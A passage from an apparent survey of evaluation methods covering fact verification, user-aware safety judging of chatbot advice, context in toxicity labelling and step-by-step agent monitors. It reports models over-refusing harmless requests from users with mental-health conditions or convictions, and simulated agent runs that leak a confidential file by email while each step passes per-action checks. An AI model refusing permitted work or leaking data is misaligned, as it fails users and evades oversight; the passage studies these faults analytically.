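S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptive facts that the source supports, α is the share of all facts that are events, and S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle degree. A false summary with six events and four descriptive facts, all supported, gets 100% from FActScore. DoveScore gives it 0.6 × 1 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 52% if the shuffle degree is 0.8, but 94% if the shuffle degree is 0.1. A score of 94% is hard to tell apart from that of a true summary with a small error, which helps explain DoveScore's poor result at the hardest level. Reversing a single pair of events can make a victim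 look like the culprit, but the formula counts only how many pairs are out of order, not how much each one matters.

DoveScore beats a plain reading of the whole summary by only one point overall and does slightly worse at the hardest level. The whole-text results are also a poor guide to what the best models could do, then or now, because most of the models tested were small, including GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the false summaries. FActScore's result would change much less with a stronger model, because even a perfect verifier will pass every event as long as the splitter lists events without their order.

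### How much context a claim should carry

Splitting can also remove details that a verifier needs to check a claim. In "She won a medal in 1986", for example, it is unclear who "she" is. The usual remedy is decontextualisation, which means rewriting the claim so that it keeps its meaning when read alone.

Replacing a pronoun with a name doesn't always make clear who a claim is about. Gunjal and Durrett describe a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is rewritten as "Ann Jansson won a medal", evidence about someone else with her name can appear to support it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. But a rewrite that also gives her birth date and club is harder to verify, because a document about the right woman may not mention either.

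Gunjal and Durrett turn this into two criteria:

- Decontextuality. The rewritten claim, read alone, must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original claim is true within its text.
- Minimality. Among the rewrites that meet this condition, the best is the one that the largest number of evidence documents fully support.

They use the term "molecular fact" for a claim that meets both criteria. To produce one, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the claim's subject and uses its background knowledge to check whether several people or things share that name. If so, it picks a type of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or birth year, and adds that detail from the text. This method handles one ambiguous name per claim and doesn't look for other missing conditions.

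Their experiment on minimality measured how often added context could make a good claim fail. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT responses and rewrote them with two existing prompts, one of which allowed more added information. When a rewrite added a second fact, they generated an article that supported everything in the response except that fact. After the rewrite, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported with the looser prompt, and 3.9% did with the stricter one. The researchers then read these cases and judged that 72.5% of those from the looser prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one did contain unnecessary information.

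This is about 10% and 2% of claims, or 6% on average. If each claim has an independent 6% chance of failing, about 60% of responses with 15 claims will contain at least one failure. Real evidence will rarely omit the exact detail a rewrite added, so these figures are closer to a measure of vulnerability than to an error rate.

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) addresses a related problem. Splitting isolates a fact, but decontextualisation adds other facts back in, so it is unclear which part of the rewritten claim the verifier has judged. The paper's method gives the verifier the small claim together with its context, so that it can interpret the claim without having to verify all of the context. Wanner et al. also find that the choice of splitting, rewriting and verifying strategy changes the factuality scores, so two published scores may differ because of the method and not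 the model.

### Scoring a claim and its conditions separately

VeriScore, another method from 2024, splits and decontextualises in one step and keeps details of time and place inside the claim. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, use a short text about France to show what this costs. The text states that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Three methods divide the population statement differently:

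| Method | What it extracts |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | Three separate claims: France has a population of 64.5 million; this figure is from 2026; this figure excludes overseas departments |
| VeriScore | One claim with the figure, the year and the exclusion |
| TriQua | A base claim (France has a population of 64.5 million) with two attached qualifiers (2026; excluding overseas departments) |

RefChecker's claim omits the figure's conditions, so it looks false when checked against a source that includes the overseas departments and gives a larger number. VeriScore keeps the conditions, but the whole claim fails even if only the year is wrong. The claim about Europe is still correct, so the text scores 1 out of 2, or 50%.

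TriQua gives the verifier the base claim with its qualifiers and has it mark the wrong parts. Each base claim and each qualifier counts as one unit, and repeated units count only once. The France text has four units, so a wrong year gives a score of 3 out of 4, or 75%.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 157 of Min and colleagues' ChatGPT biographies, which human annotators had already scored fact by fact. They ran each method with five different language models:

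| Method | Pearson correlation with human score | Spearman correlation | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 0.85–0.89 | 8.5–10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 0.86–0.88 | 8.7–9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 0.87–0.89 | 7.9–8.5 |

TriQua had the lowest error with all five models, but its lead over VeriScore was less than one percentage point each time. RefChecker matched it closely on correlation. It had the higher Spearman correlation, which compares only how the biographies rank, with three of the five models, and the higher Pearson correlation with one. With 157 biographies, a correlation near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.016, which is larger than most of these differences. (The methods scored the same biographies, so the comparison between them is somewhat more precise than that.)

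The human scores are themselves the share of atomic facts that annotators marked as supported. A method that counts small details separately, as the annotators did, has an advantage from the start. When Liu and colleagues scored each base claim together with its qualifiers as one unit, the error rose to between 9.2 and 10.1 points. This shows that separate counting comes closer to the annotators' arithmetic, and it leaves open which arithmetic is better. The scores can't show whether a biography misleads as a whole, either. A text like the Dick Hanley paragraph could get 100% from the annotators and 100% from the method, and count as perfect agreement. (Reference data in translation has a similar problem.)

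Partial credit also works poorly when the condition is the important part. Suppose a text states that a bridge can carry lorries of up to 40 tonnes, and the real limit is 4. The base claim, that the bridge can carry lorries, is true, so one unit out of two is correct, but a driver who relies on the text may overload the bridge. Neither formula accounts for how much a detail matters. VeriScore's zero is more sensible in this case, while TriQua's partial credit is more sensible for a population figure with the year slightly wrong.

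Liu and colleagues also had two AI judges check the claims extracted from 200 longer responses on varied subjects. One judge found that 98.5% of TriQua's claims followed from the original text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. VeriScore had the highest share of claims that could stand alone, at 98.0%, compared with 95.4% for TriQua and 91.3% for RefChecker. The other judge ranked the three in the same order on both questions. VeriScore's claims included more context, and the researchers noticed that it sometimes added information that the text didn't contain.

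Like FActScore, TriQua measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing a few safe facts. VeriScore and SAFE set a target of K supported facts and combine precision with the share of the target that a response reaches. A response with five supported facts and no errors has a precision of 1, but with a target of 20 its share is 0.25 and its combined score (the harmonic mean) is 0.4. Liu and colleagues leave out the target because choosing K is subjective. The target is also only a count, so a biography can reach it while omitting a fact that would change a reader's view of the person.

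### Comparing claims with all the evidence

The standard method checks each claim against its own evidence and gives it its own verdict. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) also lets evidence found for one claim count for or against the others. It treats every claim and every retrieved passage as a statement that may be true or false. A claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and a passage from a reliable source starts at 0.99. A language model then estimates whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and how likely that relationship is. An algorithm uses all of these values to compute the probability that each claim is true.

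In one example, one passage supports a claim with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. The first gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the claim, and the second gives 9 to 1 against. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of about 0.31. Allowing for the small chance that a passage is false raises this to 0.32, so the claim is still probably false. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59, and the claim is then probably true.

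Marinescu and colleagues compared three versions of their method with FActScore on the same 157 biographies. With Llama 3.1 70B as the language model, FActScore's average error was 16 percentage points. The version that compared each claim with only its own passages did worse, at 23 points. Comparing every claim with every passage reduced the error to 11 points. Adding relationships between passages left it at 11, because most related passages agreed with each other. The improvement over the simplest version therefore came from sharing evidence across the text. Four other datasets had no human labels, so the researchers couldn't measure accuracy on them, and they describe those results as comparable to those of existing methods.

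Sharing evidence between claims takes many more language model calls than checking each claim separately. Biographies in this set averaged 31 claims, with up to three Wikipedia passages for each. FActScore uses about 31 calls for verification. Comparing every claim with every passage takes up to 2,883 calls (31 × 93), and comparing the passages with each other can add as many as about 8,600 more.

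Even the fullest version does not model relationships between claims. It can detect that two sources disagree about when Dick Hanley died, but it has no rule that the man who died in 1970 must be the man born in 1936. The human annotators in the test also labelled each fact separately, so a method that detected that two men had been merged into one would not score higher for it.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

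A strong model may be able to check a claim without first splitting it into separate facts. *MiniCheck* (2024) tests this on a benchmark that combines ten datasets, with about 13,000 claims and the documents to check them against. A typical claim says that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control but that experts disagree. It contains four atomic facts, one of which is wrong because the expert in the source agrees with the airlines about the weather.

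When GPT-4 judged whole claims, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 75.3%, at a cost of $107. When it judged each atomic fact separately and passed a claim only if all its facts passed, its balanced accuracy was 75.6%, at a cost of $212. Splitting claims this way changed the scores of seven smaller, specialised checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. Decontextualising the claims, which means rewriting them so they can be understood on their own, raised GPT-4's cost to $161 without changing its accuracy. None of the smaller checkers improved either, even though the rewrites changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in the datasets where context mattered. One explanation in *MiniCheck* is that the document usually concerns the same people and events as the claim, so a model can guess what a pronoun refers to.

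The 2026 results are similar. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models on a benchmark of short, difficult claims with evidence supplied. The largest model's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with TriQua. A smaller model scored 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with TriQua. VeriScore and RefChecker did worse than TriQua with both models.

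When every part of a claim must pass, false alarms accumulate. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, and its mistakes are independent, a true claim with four facts passes only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their results, where TriQua fell short mostly by rejecting claims that the evidence supported.

Both benchmarks supply the evidence, however, and finding evidence is one of the main reasons to split a text. A search based on a whole paragraph may miss the page that confirms or refutes a single date in it. *MiniCheck* therefore limits its advice to the checking step and leaves open whether a system should still split a text to search for evidence. A system that does so could then judge the claims in their original sentences.

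## Answers judged without knowing who asked

Whether advice is good depends on who acts on it. In a study by Kempermann and colleagues, one test question asks how someone can lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. A chatbot suggested a cheap and sensible routine of weighing yourself once or twice a week, measuring your waist every two weeks, eating a bit less and walking more. An AI judge rated the answer safe for a generic user. But for one of the study's invented users, a 17-year-old girl who has only recently regained weight after anorexia, the weighing and calorie cutting could trigger a relapse. The answer does advise anyone with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional, but only after the full instructions.

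Illness is only one reason good advice can be bad for a particular user. The user may lack the money, time or knowledge a plan needs, and sometimes the risk depends on what the user intends to do with the answer. A judge who sees only the question and the answer knows none of this and, as in the tablets example, tends to picture a typical user.

### Invented users at three levels of risk

Kempermann and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn Reddit posts into plain questions without personal details. They kept 48 questions, six for each of four health themes, such as diet and substance use, and four financial themes, such as debt and buying a home. People who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that compounded each other, such as illness, debt and isolation. The study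 used three clients per level for each theme.

The chatbots saw only the question, so every client got the same answer. OpenAI's o3 model judged the answers without a profile and then with each client's profile. It rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the adequacy of the answer's safeguards, each from 1 to 7, and combined them into an overall safety score by a set of rules. The average overall scores were:

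| Subject | Chatbot | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health | GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

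Scores for highly vulnerable users dropped by about two points in every row. Scores for users with low vulnerability rose more in finance (about 0.7 points) than in health (up to 0.3).

Individual verdicts can be debatable even when the judge knows the user. Another invented client is a father of two who earns $18,000 a year from irregular gig work, has no savings and owes $3,500 on a credit card. He asks whether to invest or save a small inheritance. The answer tells him to put it in a savings account while he decides, then to build an emergency fund and pay off expensive debt. Kempermann and colleagues call the first step financially damaging because the card charges over 20% interest and savings earn about 4%. But even if the inheritance could clear the whole debt, a delay would cost him only about $47 a month. They also worry that terms such as "CD ladder" will overwhelm him and he will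 do nothing. That would be worse for him, but they are guessing how he would react.

### What the instructions added to the gap

The judge's two sets of instructions share a structure, but they differ in more than the profile. With a profile, the judge may add a point for a user with strong resources and subtract one for a user with many constraints. This rule alone could explain the whole increase for users with low vulnerability and about half of the drop for highly vulnerable ones. The judge must also rate safeguards by how well they fit the user, although the chatbot knew nothing about the user and could not have tailored them. And before the judge settles on a middling score, both versions ask it to consider extreme ones, but the blind version describes 1–2 as very dangerous and the other describes 1–2 as very safe. (Each description is right for some of the ratings, because a 7 is bad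 for likelihood and good for safeguards.)

The comparison is cleaner for users with medium vulnerability because the one-point rule doesn't apply to them. Their health advice scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower with a profile than without one, and their financial advice scored at most 0.3 points lower. Without the rule, then, part of the effect remains for health advice but little for financial advice.

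The scoring rules can also magnify a small change in the judge's opinion. If likelihood and severity are both at least 5, the overall score should be 1 or 2. So when the judge has put severity at 5, raising likelihood from 4 to 5 is enough to move an answer's rating from middling to unsafe.

The most serious weakness is the lack of expert ratings to check o3's scores. Kempermann and colleagues say these would be hard to collect because clinicians and financial advisers would need extensive training to score consistently. They rely instead on the gap's consistent direction, which shows that it doesn't depend on which chatbot wrote the answer. But o3 did all the judging, so if it exaggerates the risks to people who are poor or ill, the exaggeration would affect every comparison.

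### Adding facts to the question

People often mention something about themselves when they ask for advice, which gives a chatbot the chance to answer more safely. In their second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to each question. They chose the facts either by how much professionals said each one mattered for safe advice or by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to mention it.

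With five facts, the average score for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between the blind score and the score with a profile fell from about 1.8 to 0.8 points in finance, and from about 2 to 1.4 in health. The choice between the two rankings of facts made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because their top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance.

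The remaining gap is hard to interpret. The blind judge saw the question, which contained the same five facts the chatbot was given, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if the answers hadn't improved. The published figures also appear to average the size of each difference and ignore its direction. For users with medium vulnerability, for example, Claude's average scores for financial advice were 0.26 apart, but the reported gap was 0.64. On such a measure, random variation in the judge's scores produces a gap even if the profile has no effect. With five facts, the gap in financial advice was about as large for highly vulnerable users as for users with low vulnerability. In health advice, it was nearly twice as large for the highly vulnerable users, which is better evidence that five facts are too few.

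### Conversations with real users

Invented clients can't show how often real people receive advice that is wrong for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied nearly the same instructions to real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories and found 15,555 conversations about health. For each one, a language model collected lasting facts about the user from their earlier conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored ChatGPT's replies with and without this profile. The researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply and counted 3 or lower as high-risk.

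A profile was available for 5,657 health conversations. The judge rated 29.3% of them high-risk without the profile and 44.9% with it. Of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile, 25.8% were rated high-risk with it, and this share was almost the same in all four countries. Between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations rated high-risk without the profile were rated low-risk with it.

Ratings of fitness advice changed most. Depending on the country, the judge rated between 28% and 38% of fitness conversations as high-risk without a user profile and between 55% and 68% with one. In one conversation, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to a user who had earlier mentioned surgery on the small intestine. The judge lowered the score from 6 to 1 when it knew about the surgery.

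These instructions also contain the one-point rule, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella tested whether the change in instructions had caused the drop. They compared the three separate ratings, which were defined identically in both versions. With the profile, the judge rated harm as more likely (by 0.55 to 0.73 points) and more severe (by 0.32 to 0.39), and the safeguards as weaker (by 0.39 to 0.49). Changes in these ratings explained 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall score changed, so the one-point rule can't be the main cause. But when the judge had the profile, it was also told to search it for vulnerabilities before giving the ratings, so the test can't separate the effect of the user's facts from the effect of that instruction. Giving the judge a different user's profile with the same instructions would be one way to separate them.

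One of the researchers also read a sample of 400 conversations and found a specific fault in all 128 that the judge had rated high-risk, which supports the blind scores. The conversations that became high-risk only with a profile were not checked this way. The people in this group also aren't typical, since their conversations were riskier than average even under blind scoring.

A low score with a profile also doesn't prove that ChatGPT should have answered differently. The profile draws on everything the user typed in earlier conversations, some of which ChatGPT may not have been able to see. The oldest date from December 2022, before it could remember earlier chats. The score measures the risk to the user, not whether ChatGPT responded reasonably to the information it had. An evaluator would need a record of what ChatGPT could see to judge that.

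### Filling in a vague question

A good answer depends largely on harmless preferences. A five-day itinerary for Switzerland that suits a wealthy couple may be useless to a family on a tight budget. Malaviya and colleagues supply such details as follow-up questions with one answer each, such as "What is your budget?", "Who is travelling with you?" and "What do you like to do?" Language models wrote the questions and several possible answers to each, and GPT-4o then picked a consistent set of answers. Requests had about nine questions on average. When people checked a sample, they considered 76% of the questions important and 90% of the sets of possible answers realistic.

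Malaviya and colleagues compared three settings. In the standard one, neither the models under test nor the scorers see the details. In the other two, either the scorers alone or both the models and the scorers see them. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model won, and the rest were ties:

| Models | Scorers | Details for neither | For scorers only | For both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
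| GPT-4o – Gemini-1.5-Flash | AI | 39–53 | 54–46 | 68–32 |
| | Human | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet – Llama-3.1-405B | AI | 47–47 | 45–55 | 75–24 |
| | Human | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma-2-27B – Jamba-1.5-Large | AI | 55–39 | 47–53 | 64–36 |
| | Human | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

When only the scorers saw the details, human raters preferred the same model as before in all three pairs. AI judges changed their preference in two pairs and went from a near tie to preferring Llama in the third. Human raters and AI judges then agreed on the winner in only one pair.

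They agreed on all three winners when the models saw the details too. But those answers were new, so the last column reflects both better-informed scorers and models that could adapt. It is the most useful column for someone who plans to tell a chatbot what they need. The human results come from at most 100 questions per pair, and some of the leads are small. Without details, for example, Gemini-1.5-Flash won 40 questions and GPT-4o won 33, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

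When only the scorers had the details, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among AI judges and by 3 to 5 among people, although the increase among people was not statistically significant. The human raters had to check both answers against every detail before choosing, so the checking itself may have made them more consistent.

The details also affected the reasons scorers gave. When they saw the details, both people and AI judges cited surface qualities such as style, tone and length 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and content more often. GPT-4o sorted the reasons into these two groups and counted "fits the user's details" as content. Scorers can give that reason only if they have seen the details, so some of the shift comes from how the categories were defined.

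### The user that a default answer suits

If a chatbot knows nothing about the user, its answer will still suit some people better than others. To find out which people, Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer up to 1,000 questions for each of several attributes, such as age, income and expertise. Gemini-1.5-Pro then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each answer would be to different kinds of user. The answers were most relevant to people from Western cultures, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. They were also more relevant to people with a basic grasp of the topic than to experts.

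Human raters repeated the exercise for three attributes, with 25 questions each. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and only 0.28 for income, so the income result has the weakest support. Malaviya and colleagues therefore call the pattern a potential bias. They tested only GPT-4o's answers. If the pattern is general, it makes blind scoring worse, because a judge who pictures the comfortable user the answer suits will see nothing wrong with it.

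### Benchmarks for user-specific safety

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, a benchmark built from requests that are harmless for most people but risky for some. One example is a user with depression who asks what dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem is dangerous. The model under test receives the user's profile with the request and passes if it refuses. The benchmark contains 1,507 such requests and 429 that the model should fulfil. Its 157 profiles describe medical conditions or criminal records.

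On average, 18 models refused only 18.6% of the requests they were supposed to refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 63.8%, but it fulfilled only 69.5% of the harmless requests, compared with an average of 81.6%. It helped the 15 general-purpose models a little to first list what they should avoid for the user. Their average refusal rate rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while the share of harmless requests they fulfilled fell by about two percentage points. All the models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

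Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. An answer that helps the user and adds a careful warning counts as unsafe, even if a doctor would give the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping agent is supposed to refuse to order beer for a pregnant user, even though she may be buying it for her guests.

The benchmark could reward prejudice. To create the harmless requests, In and colleagues took harmful ones and replaced the user's profile with a general one, such as a healthy man with no criminal record. If all the replacements were like this, a model that refused every request from anyone with a medical condition or a conviction would get a perfect score. The benchmark doesn't include a person with depression who asks for a soup recipe, so it can't detect this overcaution.

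Later benchmarks test other effects of knowing the user. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, present scenarios from sensitive areas of life with and without the user's background. Six leading models gave safer responses when they had the background. But Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, found that agents often refused more tasks, including harmless ones, when the user's short biography mentioned a mental health condition. The effects were modest, and some did not hold up after correction for multiple tests. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tests whether a record of innocent chats leads a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

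### Who decides which facts count

All of these methods need someone to choose what goes into the profile. Kempermann and colleagues used a form with 14 fields, including religion and ethnicity but no separate one for medication. They asked ten professionals per theme to rank the fields by importance and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. W was 0.84 for debt, where nearly everyone put income and existing debts near the top. It was only 0.15 for substance use, which is not significantly higher than the 0.10 that random rankings would average. The final ranking of "relevant" facts for substance use is therefore close to arbitrary, but the experiment used it in the same way as the others.

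A safety filter can still lack relevant context when a language model chooses which facts about the user it receives. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a filter in which a model fills in fixed fields about the user from the chat history. A second step uses those fields to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 and decide whether to allow the request. Facts that don't fit any field are left out of the decision, and a wrong guess about the user can change it.

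Profiles from real histories also depend on how much people reveal. Only 36% of the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected came with a profile, and users may have illnesses they never mentioned. When scoring included profiles, users aged 36 and over were more likely than the youngest group to have a conversation move into the high-risk range, a difference that blind scoring had not shown. The researchers attribute this to what older users disclose, such as chronic conditions and medication, and not to ChatGPT treating them worse.

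A judge given a profile may also stereotype the user. In U-SafeBench, a model should refuse when someone convicted of arson asks for the best way to start a fire quickly, but give anyone else camping advice. Kempermann and colleagues ask their judge what additional vulnerabilities or barriers the user faces because of identity and culture, which assumes that there are some. Both of the highly vulnerable clients whose profiles the paper prints in full, the teenager and the gig worker, are African American. Their profiles differ from those of less vulnerable clients in many ways, so the scores can't show whether ethnicity had any effect.

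Changing one fact in a user's profile at a time would show whether a judge uses the profile properly. If the judge lowers the score of savings advice when only the client's ethnicity changes, it is stereotyping. If it gives a diet plan the same score after the user's anorexia is removed from the profile, it is ignoring the fact that matters most. AI judges make the same mistake with other kinds of context.

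## Messages and actions judged one at a time

Whether a reply is acceptable often depends on the message just before it. "Yes, that works" is harmless after "Can we move the meeting to Tuesday?" but dangerous after "Can I take my simvastatin with grapefruit juice?", because the juice can raise the drug to harmful levels in the blood. Whether an agent's action is acceptable also depends on its earlier actions. Sending an email is routine unless the agent has just read a confidential file, because the email might leak its contents.

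### Comments and the comments they answer

People were labelling messages one at a time before chatbots, since most early datasets of abusive online comments left out the surrounding conversation. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) tested whether leaving it out mattered. They gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion's title and the comment it replied to (the parent comment). Three people in each group rated each comment, and the researchers rounded the average to "toxic" or "not toxic".

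The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it. Workers called "Pigs Are People Too" toxic only when they could see that it answered a question about a lesbian user. One comment labeled toxic only without context spelled out two anti-gay readings of a picture, but its author was asking another editor which reading they had in mind.

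The 5.2% is a share of all comments, most of which are harmless with or without context. Raters with context called 16 comments toxic, and raters without it called only 7 of those toxic, missing more than half. Some of these differences are probably noise, because two groups of three people would disagree on a few comments even if they saw the same thing. But the effect had the same direction in a larger set, where raters called 59 of 10,000 comments toxic without the parent comment and 151 of another 10,000 with it.

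In early trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers more of the preceding conversation than they later used, and the workers tended to ignore all of it. The researchers then cut the context to the parent comment and the title. They also asked whether the parent was more, less or equally toxic compared with the comment being judged, which workers could answer only by reading the parent.

Automatic classifiers gained little from the parent comment. The AUC of Google's Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, rose from 79.3% to 81.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few comments in a random sample depend on context, so a classifier can ignore it and perform almost as well. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) found that Perspective made larger errors on the posts whose human ratings changed most with context, and suggests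 that context may visibly help only on such posts.

More recent work shows that an AI judge can do worse when it also sees the parent comment. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Deeper replies address people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Among replies, giving Haiku the parent comment increased its error in this trend from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

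The reference labels came from crowd raters who saw each comment alone, so some of Haiku's extra flags may be right. But that can't explain why Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic and passed the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". The link between toxic comments and toxic replies was stronger in ratings from people who saw the parent comment than in ratings from people who didn't, whereas for all seven language models it was weaker when they saw the parent.

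Quotation causes similar trouble, because someone who repeats an insult to object to it uses the same words as the person who made it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) reports that systems that can't tell the two apart wrongly flag posts that argue against hate. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), human annotators of recorded speech at first agreed unanimously on toxicity for only 66% of samples. They also had persistent difficulty telling a speaker's own abuse from quotation or reading aloud, even when the speaker was reading a recognisable Bible passage.

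### Labels for a question, a reply or both

In a conversation with a chatbot, an evaluator can label the user's question, the reply alone, or the two together as an exchange. These invented examples show how the labels can differ:

| Question | Reply | Question alone | Reply alone | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How can I burn down a shop without getting caught? | A refusal | Harmful | Safe | Safe |
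| Can I take my simvastatin with grapefruit juice? | "Yes, that works" | Safe | Safe | Harmful |
| How do I get candle wax off a table? | Cleaning advice with an ethnic slur | Safe | Harmful | Harmful |

In *BeaverTails* (2023), Ji, Liu and colleagues had crowd workers judge each question and answer together. Workers checked the pair against 14 categories of harm and could label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. A harmful question with a good refusal counts as safe because the answer neutralises the risk in the question. Ji and colleagues argued that a system that scores each message by its own toxicity would reject many questions that a careful answer could handle. They collected 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, and workers agreed on "safe" or "unsafe" 82% of the time. But the dataset includes only the first question of each source conversation, so its labels can't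 capture a fault that depends on a longer exchange.

Later projects differ in how they label questions and replies. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) gives the reply its own label rather than carrying over the question's label. An account of how investigators recognise arson is therefore labelled safe even if the user asked for arson techniques. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses one label for the question and another for the interaction. The interaction label depends on the model, because one model may comply with a request that another refuses.

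An evaluator who mixes datasets that label different units of text will count some correct verdicts as errors. *CourtGuard* (2026) attributes most of the disputed verdicts in a subset of BeaverTails to two causes: the dataset labels question-answer pairs, while many others label the intent of the question, and its harm categories don't match those of the policy under test.

The preceding message can also change how harmful a reply is. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) judges each reply from the companion chatbot Replika in light of the user message before it, because a reply that supports someone after a bad day may harm someone in an acute crisis.

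However, a scorer that receives the question may judge the question instead of the reply. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, had a classifier label replies with and without the question. Adding a safe question changed the labels little, but adding a harmful one made the classifier more likely to label the reply harmful, whether or not it was. Such a classifier could mark the refusal in the first row of the table as harmful because it was given the question.

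### Runs in which every step passes

An agent's run can contain dozens of actions, and checking each one separately can miss a harm that several of them cause together. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, give this a formal definition. A run is a sequence τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where a_t is the agent's action at step t and o_t is what it observes afterwards. Safety drift occurs when

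safe(a_t | context_t) = true for every t, but τ as a whole violates a safety rule.

In one example, an agent reads a confidential file, summarizes it and emails the summary to someone outside the company. A check that judges each action separately may approve all three, even though together they leak the file's contents.

Dhodapkar and Pishori describe context_t only as the action's immediate context. If context_t includes the whole run so far, a competent check would reject the email and there would be no drift. Whether a run counts as drift therefore depends on how much history the check receives, as well as on what the agent did.

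Their own monitor reduces the history to three facts: the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its latest action is reversible. The first two can only rise. Twelve rules convert the three facts into a risk level, from "safe" through "mild", "elevated" and "critical" to "violated". Reading a sensitive file puts the run at "mild", and saving a summary in a way that can be undone leaves it there. Sending the email adds network access and an irreversible action, which raises the level to "violated".

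This summary does not record the order of events. Suppose an agent sends a harmless email, reads a sensitive file, and then permanently deletes a temporary file. The run combines sensitive data, past network use and an irreversible action, so it meets the rule for a violation even though nothing has leaked.

The monitor also forecasts violations. From recorded runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated how often agents move from one risk level to another in a single step. An agent at "mild" stays there 74% of the time, moves to "elevated" 13% of the time and to "violated" 13% of the time. From "elevated", the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The probability that an agent at "mild" commits a violation within two steps is therefore

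0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is 46%. The monitor uses separate estimates for each type of task and raises an alarm when the forecast passes a threshold.

To test it, Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a Claude Sonnet agent on 40 tasks in a simulated environment, which gave 357 runs with an average of 8.3 steps. Under their rules, the agent committed a violation in all 100 research and communication runs and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. They then compared four monitors on 72 runs they had held back:

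| Monitor | Violating runs detected (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| AI judge, one action at a time | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| AI judge with the three latest actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| SafetyDrift | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

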